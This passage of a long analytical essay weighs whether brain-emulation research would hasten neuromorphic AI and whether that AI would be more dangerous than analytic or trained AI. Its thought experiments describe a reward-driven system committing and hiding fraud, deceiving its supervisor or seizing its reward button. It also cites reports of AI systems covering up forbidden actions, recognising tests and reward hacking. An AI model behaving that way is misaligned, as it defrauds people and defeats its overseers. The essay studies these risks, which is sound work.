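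Tsao's programme is based on the hypothesis that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, somewhat as a language builds sentences from words. Her team plans first to record many neurons while animals see and do a wide variety of things. It will then try to write activity patterns into the brain and check whether they produce the perceptions that the proposed rules predict. This would be a demanding test, because a model that fits the recordings could still fail when the team tried to create a new perception. Astera itself says the framework is still a hypothesis.

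George's division will try to use such findings in AI. Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the division's web page, lists several of its research questions:

- How can an agent keep learning from experience as its surroundings change?
- When rewards are rare, how can it tell which of its actions earned them?
- Which structures does it need for reasoning about things that did not happen?
- What can the structure of the cortex teach engineers about learning from little data?

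The division calls its work exploratory and measures progress on tasks where people still do much better than AI. Its announcements include no results on such tasks. The achievements they mention came earlier, such as software from George's former company, Vicarious, that learned from relatively few examples to solve the distorted-text puzzles websites use to block bots.

McCaleb's stated goal is "safe, efficient and aligned AGI", where "aligned" means having goals that fit human values. He argues that nobody can yet reliably explain current models' decisions or keep their goals aligned in situations they weren't trained for. He expects systems based on the brain's principles to be more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive. He may be right about perception. An AI that divided a scene into objects as people do might make fewer baffling mistakes, and people might find its reasoning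 easier to follow. But two people can see the world the same way and want opposite things, so similar thinking doesn't guarantee acceptable goals. McCaleb's announcement gives no method for ensuring that an AI that thinks like a human would also have acceptable goals.

Tsao's approach could lead to real understanding if it works, since a team that can write a chosen perception into a brain knows a good deal about how the brain represents it. Astera also intends to share its research openly, outside traditional journals, because McCaleb believes that distributing work across the field is better for progress toward AGI. Other AI developers, including those less interested in safety, could then use the findings.

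### Little to offer, or little need

Little has transferred from brain research to AI so far. This may be because neuroscientists have had little to offer AI developers, in which case transfer will probably increase as brain data improve. Or developers may not need neuroscientists' help, in which case they would probably ignore even good findings.

Zador and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that complete fly connectomes, recordings from tens of thousands of neurons, and tools for switching chosen cells on and off now make it possible to extract specific algorithms from the brain. In their view, current AI is weak at acting in the physical world, learning after training has ended, and working with little energy and data, all of which brains do well.

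Continual learning is a useful test case. When engineers train a network on something new, it often loses some of what it knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zador and colleagues point to the brain's division of labour, in which the hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes, then replays them during sleep so that the cortex can slowly absorb what they have in common. Researchers have known this outline since the 1990s, so if AI developers still lack a good solution, the outline alone was evidently not enough to produce one.

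The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) describes a modelling study which suggests that the brain protects old memories by inhibiting particular dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Groups of neurons that store different memories could then overlap without one memory erasing another. This is not yet an established fact about brains or a method for AI, which fits the view that neuroscience has had little to offer AI developers so far.

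Sutton's current work fits the opposite view. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their new company Oak Lab, reports Sutton's opinion that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop. This algorithm keeps a network able to learn by regularly resetting a few of its least useful units. Engineers did not need new brain data to devise it. Sutton has a company to promote, and Flourish and Astera have programmes, but none of them has yet shown that its approach is the one that will work.

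Hassabis and colleagues gave a more general reason to study brains. Of the enormous number of possible designs for an intelligent machine, few are likely to work, and the human brain is the only proof that one does. This argument was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because trained AI has since advanced very quickly without brain data. It may still hold for energy use. A developer who needs no help making an AI more capable might still pay a great deal for an algorithm that ran it on a twelfth of the power.

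Past trends may also be a poor guide if brain data become useful only above some level of detail. In an online exchange, *The relative importance of existing insights extracted from neuroscience*, one participant suggested that brain scanning might be useless to AI for decades and then suddenly become useful once its resolution was high enough. Another agreed that finer measurements might give developers a more useful kind of insight, but still considered the current trend an important indicator. The fly models give each position a little support, because they reproduce behaviour far better than earlier data would have allowed, but so far only behaviour that engineers could already program.

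The first explanation seems more likely for continual learning and energy use, where the brain has clear advantages and its methods are still poorly understood. The second seems more likely for most other abilities. Convolutional networks improved when engineers moved away from the biology, and the temporal-difference rule came from analysing the problem.

### Demand for the brain's algorithms

Premise 2 requires only one capable AI developer to take an interest in brains. Flourish and Astera are examples of such developers. Google could also use brain findings early. Its researchers helped map the male fly's nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*). The NeuroAI Workshop (2026) lists Blake Richards, a Google research manager, as a speaker. The workshop will meet in February 2027 to discuss turning principles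 of cortical circuits into better AI models.

These efforts are small for the industry. If Astera spends its two commitments evenly over ten years, it will spend about $160 million a year. Even if Flourish spent its entire $500 million in one year, the combined total would be about $660 million. The Next Web puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at more than $650 billion, about a thousand times as much. Research budgets and data-centre spending are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to show where most developers expect progress to come from.

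Someone would therefore almost certainly try to use a promising finding about the brain. The attempt is much less certain to produce better AI than developers can already train. Neuromorphic AI would have to be better in some respect to change which kind of advanced AI comes first.

Flourish and Astera are looking for the brain's algorithms on purpose, without trying to emulate a brain, and would presumably continue if nobody ever worked on emulation. They are therefore not examples of the byproduct that Benson-Tilsen's case against emulation research warns about. They are good evidence that AI developers would use partial results from an emulation project, but they also make it harder to blame such a project for neuromorphic AI that might have arrived anyway. The project's effect would depend on whether it gave companies like Flourish data that they could not soon have collected themselves.

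## Whether neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than analytic AI

Premise 3 is that neuromorphic AI would be more dangerous than the AI that would otherwise have come first. The break-even calculation showed that the case against emulation research depends mostly on this premise. Writers on AI risk give three reasons for it. People could build neuromorphic AI without fully understanding it. Its untidy structure would make it hard to prove anything about it or to choose its goals. And it might have human abilities without the motives that restrain most humans.

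### Success without understanding

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) says he would rather see AI designed from first principles than borrowed from the brain. A team working from first principles will probably fail unless it deeply understands what it is doing, but a team that copies the brain can succeed without that understanding because evolution has already found a design that works. He compares this to copying an exam answer, which takes less understanding than working it out.

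Byrnes thinks building a brain-like AI would require only a modest understanding of the brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he calls reaching that level of understanding "dramatically easier" than understanding the brain itself. He compares it to knowing how to train a convolutional network, which many people can do without being able to explain what the trained network has learned.

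Without such an explanation, a team has to rely on tests. Mathematicians can prove that the standard route-planning algorithm finds the shortest path on every map where no road has a negative length. Someone who had only a copied planner, and didn't understand how it worked, could try it on many maps. If it passed 10,000 randomly chosen tests, they could be 95% confident that it failed on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar maps. At that failure rate, a system making a million decisions a day would get 300 wrong. The tester would also learn little about maps unlike the ones they tried. For a very capable AI, the situations that matter most are those in which it could successfully resist correction, and nobody can safely test those in advance.

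Copying a circuit doesn't require understanding it, but a careful team could still work out how the circuit functions after copying it, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with the fly's motion detectors. If several teams are racing, though, the ones that skip this step will tend to finish sooner.

### Proofs and goals

Bostrom would like developers to prove theorems about how an AI will behave as it grows more intelligent. A network copied from a brain is poorly suited to such proofs, and it may also have no obvious place to put a goal. An engineer can edit one formula to make a route planner save fuel instead of time. In a copied brain, whatever works as a goal might be spread over millions of synapses.

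Analytic AI may have little advantage here. Nobody has yet designed an analytic AGI to prove anything about, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports an argument that proofs will probably be hard for any kind of AGI. The review leaves open whether mathematical guarantees will ever justify more trust than people might place in a brain emulation or a neuromorphic AI.

A clear design can also be dangerous, because being able to specify a system's goal helps only if its designers know which goal to specify. Bostrom mentions AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more, and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need a physically impossible amount of computing power. Bostrom writes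 that, as best anyone can tell, it would destroy the world, even though its definition is short and its goal is explicit.

The brain may also be more orderly than this argument assumes. If Byrnes is right, its goals and its intelligence come from fairly separate sources.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. In his view, its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through learning. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates functions such as hunger and temperature. Its largely inborn circuits run reflexes and supply the drives and rewards that train the learning subsystem.

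A mouse, for instance, flees from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a diving bird. Evolution could wire this reflex into the brainstem but not into the visual cortex, because which cortical neurons come to represent birds depends on what each mouse sees.

In the temporal-difference rule described earlier, the steering subsystem would supply the reward r and the learning subsystem would store the estimates V, though a brain has many kinds of reward, not a single number. A squirrel and a person could then have similar learning algorithms but learn to do very different things, because burying nuts is rewarding to the squirrel and winning respect is rewarding to the person.

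Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, found support for this division in atlases that sort mouse neurons by the genes they express. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most types of neurons. One would expect this pattern if evolution enlarged the learning subsystem by repeating the same modules and extended the steering subsystem by adding a specialized circuit for each new job.

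Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and thank him for help with the writing, so their interpretation is not independent of him, although the atlases are. The variety of cells could instead be explained by the brainstem's control of breathing and swallowing, which would need specialised circuits whether or not the same region set an animal's goals. Experiments that stimulate these regions provide more direct evidence. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itching or the experience of isolation. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation has brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity.

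Byrnes believes that an AI could become generally intelligent with only a few human-like drives, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to attend to people and speech, and would not need compassion, guilt or a sense of fairness. His main evidence is that some people who seem to lack these feelings can still plan, reason and do science. This is good evidence that intelligence can exist without the usual social motives, but weaker evidence that it could develop without any, because, as Byrnes acknowledges, even these people have some social drives.

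### A copied cortex with a new reward

Suppose a company has a working copy of the human cortex and the rest of the learning subsystem, including its plasticity rules. It has not worked out the hypothalamus or brainstem, so its engineers must supply their own reward. They want the system to make money, so they reward it for increases in a bank balance, with a little extra for curiosity to get it started. The bank balance is Byrnes's example, and he thinks it would work well for a while.

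The system begins with random connections and gradually learns about language, people and business. It discovers that polite, honest work raises the bank balance, so it works that way and the company is pleased. Later it becomes competent enough to find other methods, such as hacking into the bank. AI systems have already found unintended ways to raise their scores on a small scale. Chen and Macosko recall one that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect power-ups, because that scored more points than finishing the race.

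Suppose an honest sale brings in $10, while a fraud brings in $100 if it succeeds and costs $50 if somebody detects it, which happens a fifth of the time. On average the fraud is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = $70, so a system that learns only from the money it gains or loses will come to prefer fraud. A human seller faces the same payoffs but may also feel guilt, which this system lacks. If the guilt is as unpleasant as losing more than $60, the seller does better to stay honest.

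The copied cortex has no guilt, so the engineers have to deter it from fraud another way. If they detect frauds with probability p, a fraud earns 100 − 150p dollars on average, which is less than the $10 from an honest sale only when p is above 0.6. A more capable system will hide its frauds better and lower p. Guilt is more reliable because people can feel it even when nobody finds out.

Such a system would probably understand kindness well and could pass an ethics exam, but on Byrnes's account that knowledge would give it no reason to behave ethically except as a means to something else. A good upbringing would not be enough to make it kind either. Children learn from praise and affection partly because their inborn drives make these rewarding, whereas this system would value praise only as a way to get money.

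The engineers could reward approval directly by giving a supervisor a button to press whenever the system behaved well. The system would then learn to do whatever led to presses. At first that would mostly be good behaviour, but eventually it might include deceiving the supervisor or taking control of the button.

The remaining option is to copy the human social drives, which nobody yet knows how to do. The steering subsystem probably contains hundreds of circuits, and the social ones may be especially hard to work out. A circuit that rewards someone for comforting a sad friend has to detect that the other person is a friend and is sad. But the cortex learns the concepts "friend" and "sad", and an inborn circuit has no direct access to them. The mouse's reflex is much simpler because an expanding dark shape looks the same to every mouse.

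The company might instead copy the cortex of a kind adult, including everything that person had learned. The copy would probably start out kind, but if it kept learning from the new reward, its old values could fade. Suppose it learns by the temporal-difference rule with α = 0.1, and its estimate of the value of helping a friend starts at 8. If helping now brings no reward and leads to nothing else of value, the estimate falls by a tenth each time the copy helps, reaching about 2.8 after ten times. No one knows whether a real cortex would change that fast. Freezing the copy's connections would preserve its values but prevent it from learning.

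A whole emulation would avoid this problem if it accurately copied the person's own steering subsystem. That subsystem is less than a tenth of the brain, but it has many specialised circuits, so it could be the last part that researchers get right. Byrnes warns that if a team understood the cortex first and attempted an emulation anyway, the copy might be as clever as the original person but have the wrong drives. He tentatively suggests that the team could run the copy for about a minute, ask it what felt different, and use the answer to correct the drives.

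The thought experiment is a strong argument that a copied cortex would be less safe than a good emulation, but a much weaker argument that it would be less safe than analytic AI, which wouldn't feel guilt either. An analytic system rewarded for the same bank balance would have the same reason to commit fraud, although its makers might be able to predict it. On motives alone, a neuromorphic AI would be more dangerous only if it had copied some harmful human drives, such as jealousy or a hunger for status, without the ones that usually restrain them. That could happen by accident in a partial copy. Bostrom expected crude emulations to produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before anyone managed a faithful one.

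### When the alternative is trained AI

The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained rather than analytic. If trained AI would come first without a push for emulation, premise 3 has to be that neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than trained AI.

Bostrom's own argument complicates this comparison. In the same article, he called brute-force methods, such as evolving programs by trial and error on a huge scale, undesirable because, like neuromorphic AI, they could succeed without full understanding. Training a language model differs from evolving a program, but it also uses large amounts of computing power in place of insight.

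Interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, introduces its interpretability research on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) said in December that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has grown. AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

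Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One of the more successful new tools translates a model's internal state into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and a second copy to recover the numbers from the description. Training makes the descriptions more informative, because leaving out something important makes the numbers harder to recover, but it does not directly require the descriptions to be true. The team used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model's internal state represented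 the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its products, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

Interpretability tools can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random connections, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and the standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions.

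Some researchers are much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the neurons in trained networks are far easier to understand than most of the field believed. In a 2023 project Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of a model's neurons seemed interpretable. With better tools and a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks suggest that roughly 90% of the units examined have one main function. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous commentator testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether this applies to those companies' unpublished designs, but thinks it reasonable to expect that some of it does.

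If Cammarata is right, trained AI is closer to analytic AI than it seems, which strengthens premise 3. But knowing the job of every neuron falls short of knowing what the whole model will do. Jonas and Kording had complete data on a processor but did not arrive at an explanation of it.

Neuromorphic AI would probably be at least as hard to understand as a language model. A large system trained with the cortex's learning algorithm would also contain billions of learned parameters, and researchers might have to rebuild their tools to study them. Language models have two other advantages that a copied cortex might lack if it learned mainly from its reward. They do some of their reasoning in text that people can read, though Lindsey warns that newer models do more of it without writing it out. And they learn first from human writing, so they can imitate ordinary human conduct fairly well before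 any reward shapes them.

These reasons to expect neuromorphic AI to be somewhat worse than trained AI are not strong. Even Byrnes, who thinks brain-like AI would be very dangerous by default, has written that he is unsure whether the world would be better off if language models reached superhuman ability first. Premise 3 is therefore plausible if the alternative is analytic AI, but close to undecided if the alternative is trained AI.

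### Four kinds of AI compared

| | Understanding | Control of goals | Human motives | Ease of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole emulation | Parts known, whole perhaps not; ordinary knowledge of people helps | Mostly by choosing whom to copy | Yes, if the inborn drives are accurate | Can restart from a saved state; may recognise a test |
| Neuromorphic AI | From good to very poor | Engineers may write the reward, but not what the system learns to want | Only those that somebody copies | As for an emulation, but knowledge of people is a less reliable guide |
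| Trained AI | Partial | Shaped by training, unreliably | Imitated from human writing; unclear how deep they go | Cheap and extensive; some models recognise tests |
| Analytic AI | Good | Explicit, but the stated goal may be a bad one | None unless somebody designs them in | Proofs can supplement tests |

Analytic AI does best on understanding and control of goals, but only in principle, because no analytic system has anything like the general ability of a language model. The other three kinds of AI either exist now or would come from a brain that already exists.

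Neuromorphic and analytic AI differ less in how they can be tested than one might expect. A route planner, a language model, an emulated person and a copied cortex are all software, so engineers can run any of them thousands of times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a living person. Good behaviour is hard to interpret, though, because a system that recognises a test might behave well only for the test. A route planner can't do this, but the other three might. With an emulated person, testers could at least draw on a lifetime's experience of when people lie.

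Users' experience with people could mislead them about a neuromorphic AI. If it talked and hesitated like a person, they might assume that it also felt sorry for them.

### The case for brain-like AI

Some neuroscientists think AI should become more like the brain to make it safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore fairly safely and cooperate. These abilities come from the structure of the brain and the way it learns, so researchers who understood them might be able to build them into AI.

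Mineault and colleagues evaluate several ways of doing this. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an AI misidentify it, so one proposal is to model an animal's visual system closely, find out what makes it robust, and build that into AI. Another is to infer the brain's own reward functions, which is close to what the engineers in the thought experiment needed. A third is to apply the methods of neuroscience to existing AI systems, which could make them safer without building neuromorphic AI. The dead salmon study shows that those methods need care, though.

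They propose copying only selected properties of the brain, after isolating and understanding them, because a naive copy of the whole brain would reproduce human faults such as waging war, favouring one's own group and being easy to manipulate. They also prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do.

An AI built this way would be neuromorphic, but its makers would understand what they had copied and why. The byproduct that Benson-Tilsen fears would instead come from people using whatever parts of the brain become available. Mineault and Bostrom could both be right, because copying selected drives might be safer than training a language model, while exploiting a half-understood cortex might be more dangerous than either. But the selective approach takes longer because it has to wait for the steering subsystem, while a company that wants only ability can start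 as soon as it has the cortex.

Later work extends the optimistic case. In a signed contribution to the workshop report by Zador and colleagues, Zador suggests learning from the social instincts of cooperative species and from how humans used those instincts to domesticate animals. The comparison with domestication is encouraging but incomplete, because breeders chose among animals that had little power over them. Developers who kept only the AI systems that behaved well in tests could inadvertently select for systems that recognise when they are being tested.

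*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) proposes adding actions, hierarchical structure and memory of particular events to current AI, to make it safer and easier to interpret. These features would probably also make it more capable, so the net effect on safety is hard to predict. In *Position Paper* (2025), Minai argues that expectations about safe AGI should draw much more on animals and humans, the only general intelligences that exist. That seems sensible, but nobody can guarantee how a person will behave either.

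Chen and Macosko come closest to a concrete diagnosis, suggesting that AI may be hard to align because it has something like a learning subsystem without a rich enough steering subsystem. They observe that developers usually train a language model first and adjust its behaviour afterwards, using a reward that another model has inferred from people's ratings, whereas evolution gave animals many opposing drives that check one another. Their argument supports studying human drives, but it doesn't show that a set of drives that works in a person would still work in a far more powerful system.

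An older argument for preferring neuromorphic AI is that people already know so much about human drives. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports this view from 2017, when its proponents hoped to use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the AI's training. They also suggested that social drives might be essential for developing human-like thinking. If so, an intelligent neuromorphic AI would almost certainly have them, and the thought experiment would be much less worrying.

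One proponent has since decided the approach is not enough. Social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, and people behave well partly because their societies expect it. An AGI might not live in such a society. People with normal instincts have taken part in slavery and genocide, which suggests that those instincts offer limited protection when society fails.

Choosing a gentler animal would not obviously help. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 27*, one reader proposed elephants as a model because they are intelligent and do not hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

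### Evidence that would decide the question

The most useful evidence would be a social drive that works in software. Researchers could look for the circuits that lead a mouse to comfort a distressed companion, reproduce them in software and connect them to an artificial learner. They could then test whether the learner kept helping when helping was no longer rewarded, when no one seemed to be watching, and after it had become much more capable. If it did, and a similar learner without the circuits did not, the optimistic case would be much stronger. The evidence would still be preliminary, because a mouse's drives may differ from a human's in important ways.

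It would also help to know whether a learner can become broadly intelligent without social drives. Byrnes predicts that it can. If teams trying to build brain-like AI repeatedly found that their systems failed to learn language or planning until given an interest in people, the third ground for premise 3 would be much weaker, though a system could be interested in people without caring about them.

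Researchers could compare how well they understand neuromorphic and trained AI by extending a test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have used, in which automated investigators try to find what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. They could train a language model and a network that uses a brain-derived learning algorithm to about the same level of ability, give both the same hidden bad goal, and measure how often the investigators find it in each. No brain-derived network is yet capable enough for a fair comparison. If Flourish or Astera produces one, the developer could run this test before release.

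## Which kinds of brain research lead toward neuromorphic AI

A brain emulation needs a wiring map, a model of how each neuron and synapse behaves, the rules by which they change, and a computer that can run the emulation. Research on one of these inputs leads toward neuromorphic AI if AI developers could use its results long before the other inputs are ready.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model as largely independent problems, so it may be possible to speed up one without the other. In an online discussion in 2020, one participant suggested that it would be safe to speed up scanning but not the modelling of neurons. Evolution has presumably fitted the brain's wiring to the behaviour of real neurons, so the wiring might be of little use with artificial neurons that behave differently. Another participant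 replied that an emulation project would produce expensive data for decades before it had a whole human brain, and that somebody would surely use the data in the meantime, for example by training networks to imitate recorded brain activity. The first participant hadn't considered this and conceded that it might get around the problem.

### Wiring maps

A wiring map only partly determines a brain's activity. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Barry Bentley, who reported that in the roundworm, a synapse connects only about 1% of the neuron pairs whose activity is correlated. Bentley concluded that signals outside the synapses are important. Some of the correlations could also come from longer chains of synapses or from shared inputs, so the wiring may explain more than the 1% suggests. Wiring was also enough to reproduce some inborn reflexes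 in the fly models.

Byrnes's 2023 case for connectomics, the mapping of connectomes, depends on what a map would show in different parts of the brain. In the cortex, it would mostly show the results of learning. A synapse with a strength of 0.8 could have reached it in one large step or eight small ones, and it could have grown because two neurons fired together or because a reward followed. The map would show 0.8 in every case. Someone with the map would be like an engineer who had every number in a trained language model but not the program that trained it.

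The cortex is also the region where a bigger map would add least. Its circuits are similar from place to place, so a small sample shows much of how the whole is organized, and researchers have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. The MICrONS dataset maps the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, including more than 500 million synapses, and contains recordings from over 70,000 of its neurons. Other teams have catalogued the genes that each type of cortical cell expresses. Byrnes thinks that laboratories with small grants probably measured long ago whatever a whole-brain map could reveal about a patch of cortex.

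The deeper regions that supply drives and rewards are less uniform. Byrnes says they contain a few thousand small groups of neurons with different functions, so studying one group reveals little about the others. Researchers know some groups well, such as the hunger circuits, because they are relevant to obesity. But they carefully characterise only about ten groups a year. If there are 3,000 groups, finishing at that rate would take 300 years. A map would show the inputs and outputs of every group at once, which would help researchers choose the most important ones to study. It would not reveal which groups make an animal care about others, so researchers would still need theories and experiments.

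Byrnes wants researchers to understand the brain's drives before the cortex, because a company that understood only the cortex could build a very capable AI without knowing how to make it kind. He thinks neuroscience is heading toward the opposite order. Nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how a reward changes what the brain has learned, but seldom how the brain works out that something is rewarding.

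This is a good argument that maps of the deeper regions would help safety more than maps of the cortex, though it is less certain that they would help enough. Many signals in those regions are neuropeptides, which a plain wiring map leaves out, and Byrnes himself worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's.

He also thinks a map could help emulation catch up. If researchers already had a complete human connectome when they worked out the brain's algorithms, emulation and brain-like AI might arrive at almost the same time. With luck and good secrecy, emulation might come first by a year or two. But he lists several ways this could fail. The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from how the brain runs them, so engineers would have to translate a person's memories into a new format and might lose some of them. AI developers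 could also use artificial components in place of any part of the brain they didn't yet understand, while an emulation team would have to wait until it understood that part.

The map would also have to be finished early enough to affect which kind of advanced AI comes first. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that it was not crazy to hope for a human connectome in the 2030s. A software engineer from a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that even a mouse connectome within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's errors in the cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, a human brain would take about 300 billion hours and a mouse brain about 245 million. AI is rapidly reducing this work, but a human connectome may have to wait for better AI, and could then arrive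 too late.

### Five brains for $150 million

In 2025, Marblestone and Payne proposed in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the US Congress pay for maps of this kind. For $150 million over five years, a temporary non-profit organisation would map the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Comparing the maps would show which reward circuits these mammals share and which might explain their different social behaviour.

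Marblestone and Payne, like Chen and Macosko, think that AI lacks the competing drives that restrain a mammal's impulses. They argue that current training shapes an AI's outward behaviour but seems to leave its internal goals unchanged. They hope that a complete map of a mammal's reward circuits, which nobody has yet made for any species, could serve as a reference design for AI.

The budget comes to $30 million per brain. It's this low partly because the organisation would reuse the same $50 million of equipment for every brain, and partly because the budget depends on new imaging methods working on whole brains. Both writers have an interest in the plan. Payne leads E11 Bio, which develops such methods, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which promotes organisations of this type. The proposal is also not independent support for Byrnes, because Marblestone commented on a draft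 of Byrnes's 2023 argument and the proposal lists Byrnes's work as further reading.

Under the proposal, the organisation would publish the maps without trying to keep them from people who want to build more capable AI. From the third year, any AI laboratory could search them through an online viewer. The maps would cover the cortex as well as the reward circuits. Marblestone and Payne also suggest that the wiring could serve as a template for energy-efficient chips. These chips would be neuromorphic hardware, but AI developers could use the same data. They plan a final workshop with defence and health agencies on medical treatments and brain-inspired "spin-offs".

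### Whether to publish a map

In 2026, Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes debated connectomics in the discussion below Benson-Tilsen's essay, and they agreed on many points. Byrnes said that if someone told him only that they planned to do emulation research, he would guess it was harmful. Benson-Tilsen's essay allows that connectomics might be an exception, and Benson-Tilsen added in the discussion that a project that only mapped connections wouldn't produce an emulation by itself.

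Benson-Tilsen still objected to publishing a map, because someone could use a mouse connectome to build the enlarged cortex described earlier. A map of the human cortex might also contain useful ideas that mouse data don't. Byrnes replied that a map might show what an animal knows, but language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge. In his view, the dangerous ability is working out something new, and a map of the brain at one moment reveals little about how it does that.

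Even if Byrnes is right about what maps show, Benson-Tilsen's worry would be justified if ordinary training made a copied cortex more capable than other networks. Developers would then not need the mouse's own learning rules. There is no sign of such an advantage so far, although good data on small pieces of cortex already exist. Benson-Tilsen accepted that the quality of these data was some evidence for Byrnes's side.

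Benson-Tilsen's other objection concerns research funders. Many researchers have said they would accept slightly faster AI progress in return for much more safety progress, and both sides agree that the results have been bad. According to Benson-Tilsen, funders could not foresee this and paid for some significantly harmful work. Benson-Tilsen compares them to buyers at a used-car lot, who know there is probably a good deal somewhere but can't tell which car it is. On this view, funders should remain doubtful even when given a persuasive argument that a project is safe.

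Byrnes called this an overreaction. He said that refusing to accept any risk of speeding up AI would make it impossible to publish safety work, including a paper Benson-Tilsen had co-authored. Benson-Tilsen agreed about the paper and said publishing it had probably been a mistake.

Byrnes prefers to ask whether developers need a finding to build powerful AI. If they do, somebody will discover it before powerful AI arrives, so safety researchers gain little by publishing it early. Developers have to know how a system can learn from a reward, but they can mostly ignore which reward would make it kind, so safety researchers have to work that out themselves. Benson-Tilsen suspects that if work is safe because developers don't need it, it will also fail, since it avoids the core of how intelligence works.

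Byrnes's test is useful, but it is easier to apply to research questions than to data. Researchers can study loneliness without studying how the cortex learns, but a whole-brain map contains data on both. A map of only the hypothalamus and brainstem would fit his argument better than the whole-brain maps that Marblestone and Payne propose, though it would omit much of the wiring between the drive circuits and the cortex.

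The two ended the debate without agreeing. Byrnes thought they might disagree because Benson-Tilsen cares more about delaying AGI, while Byrnes himself cares more about preparing for it. Another participant doubted that connectomics would contribute much to either AI capabilities or safety, because AI that draws little on the brain is advancing so quickly.

Flourish plans to study cortical columns with electron microscopes, looking for a learning algorithm in data that Byrnes expects to reveal little about learning. The plan is evidence only of what the company's founders believe, so it doesn't count against Byrnes. If the resulting maps led Flourish to a learning rule that earlier research had missed, he would be wrong on an important point. If the company spent years making maps and then built its AI from other ideas, that would support him.

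### Recordings of activity

Recording which neurons are active while an animal sees, moves or decides can reveal what a group of cells represents, but it often leaves the mechanism uncertain. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different settings of a circuit can produce the same activity. For example, a neuron might fire ten times a second because excitation adds 20 spikes per second and inhibition removes 10, or because excitation adds 12 and inhibition removes 2. More recordings of the undisturbed neuron would not show which is true, but switching off the inhibition would, because the neuron would then fire 20 times a second in the first case and 12 in the second.

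An emulation team needs the brain's true settings, because the wrong ones may fail in a new situation, while an AI developer can use any settings that work. Imperfect recordings are therefore more useful for building AI than for building an emulation.

Recordings may also reveal more about the cortex than about the drives. Optical methods work best near the brain's surface, while the hypothalamus lies at its base. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay noted that if human kindness depends on deep regions, these methods may do little for safety. Electrodes can reach deeper, and another reader pointed to work on ultrasound that might eventually record single neurons throughout the brain. For now, the fastest-growing recording methods probably reveal more about the cortex, which Byrnes would prefer researchers to understand last.

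### Models trained to predict brain activity

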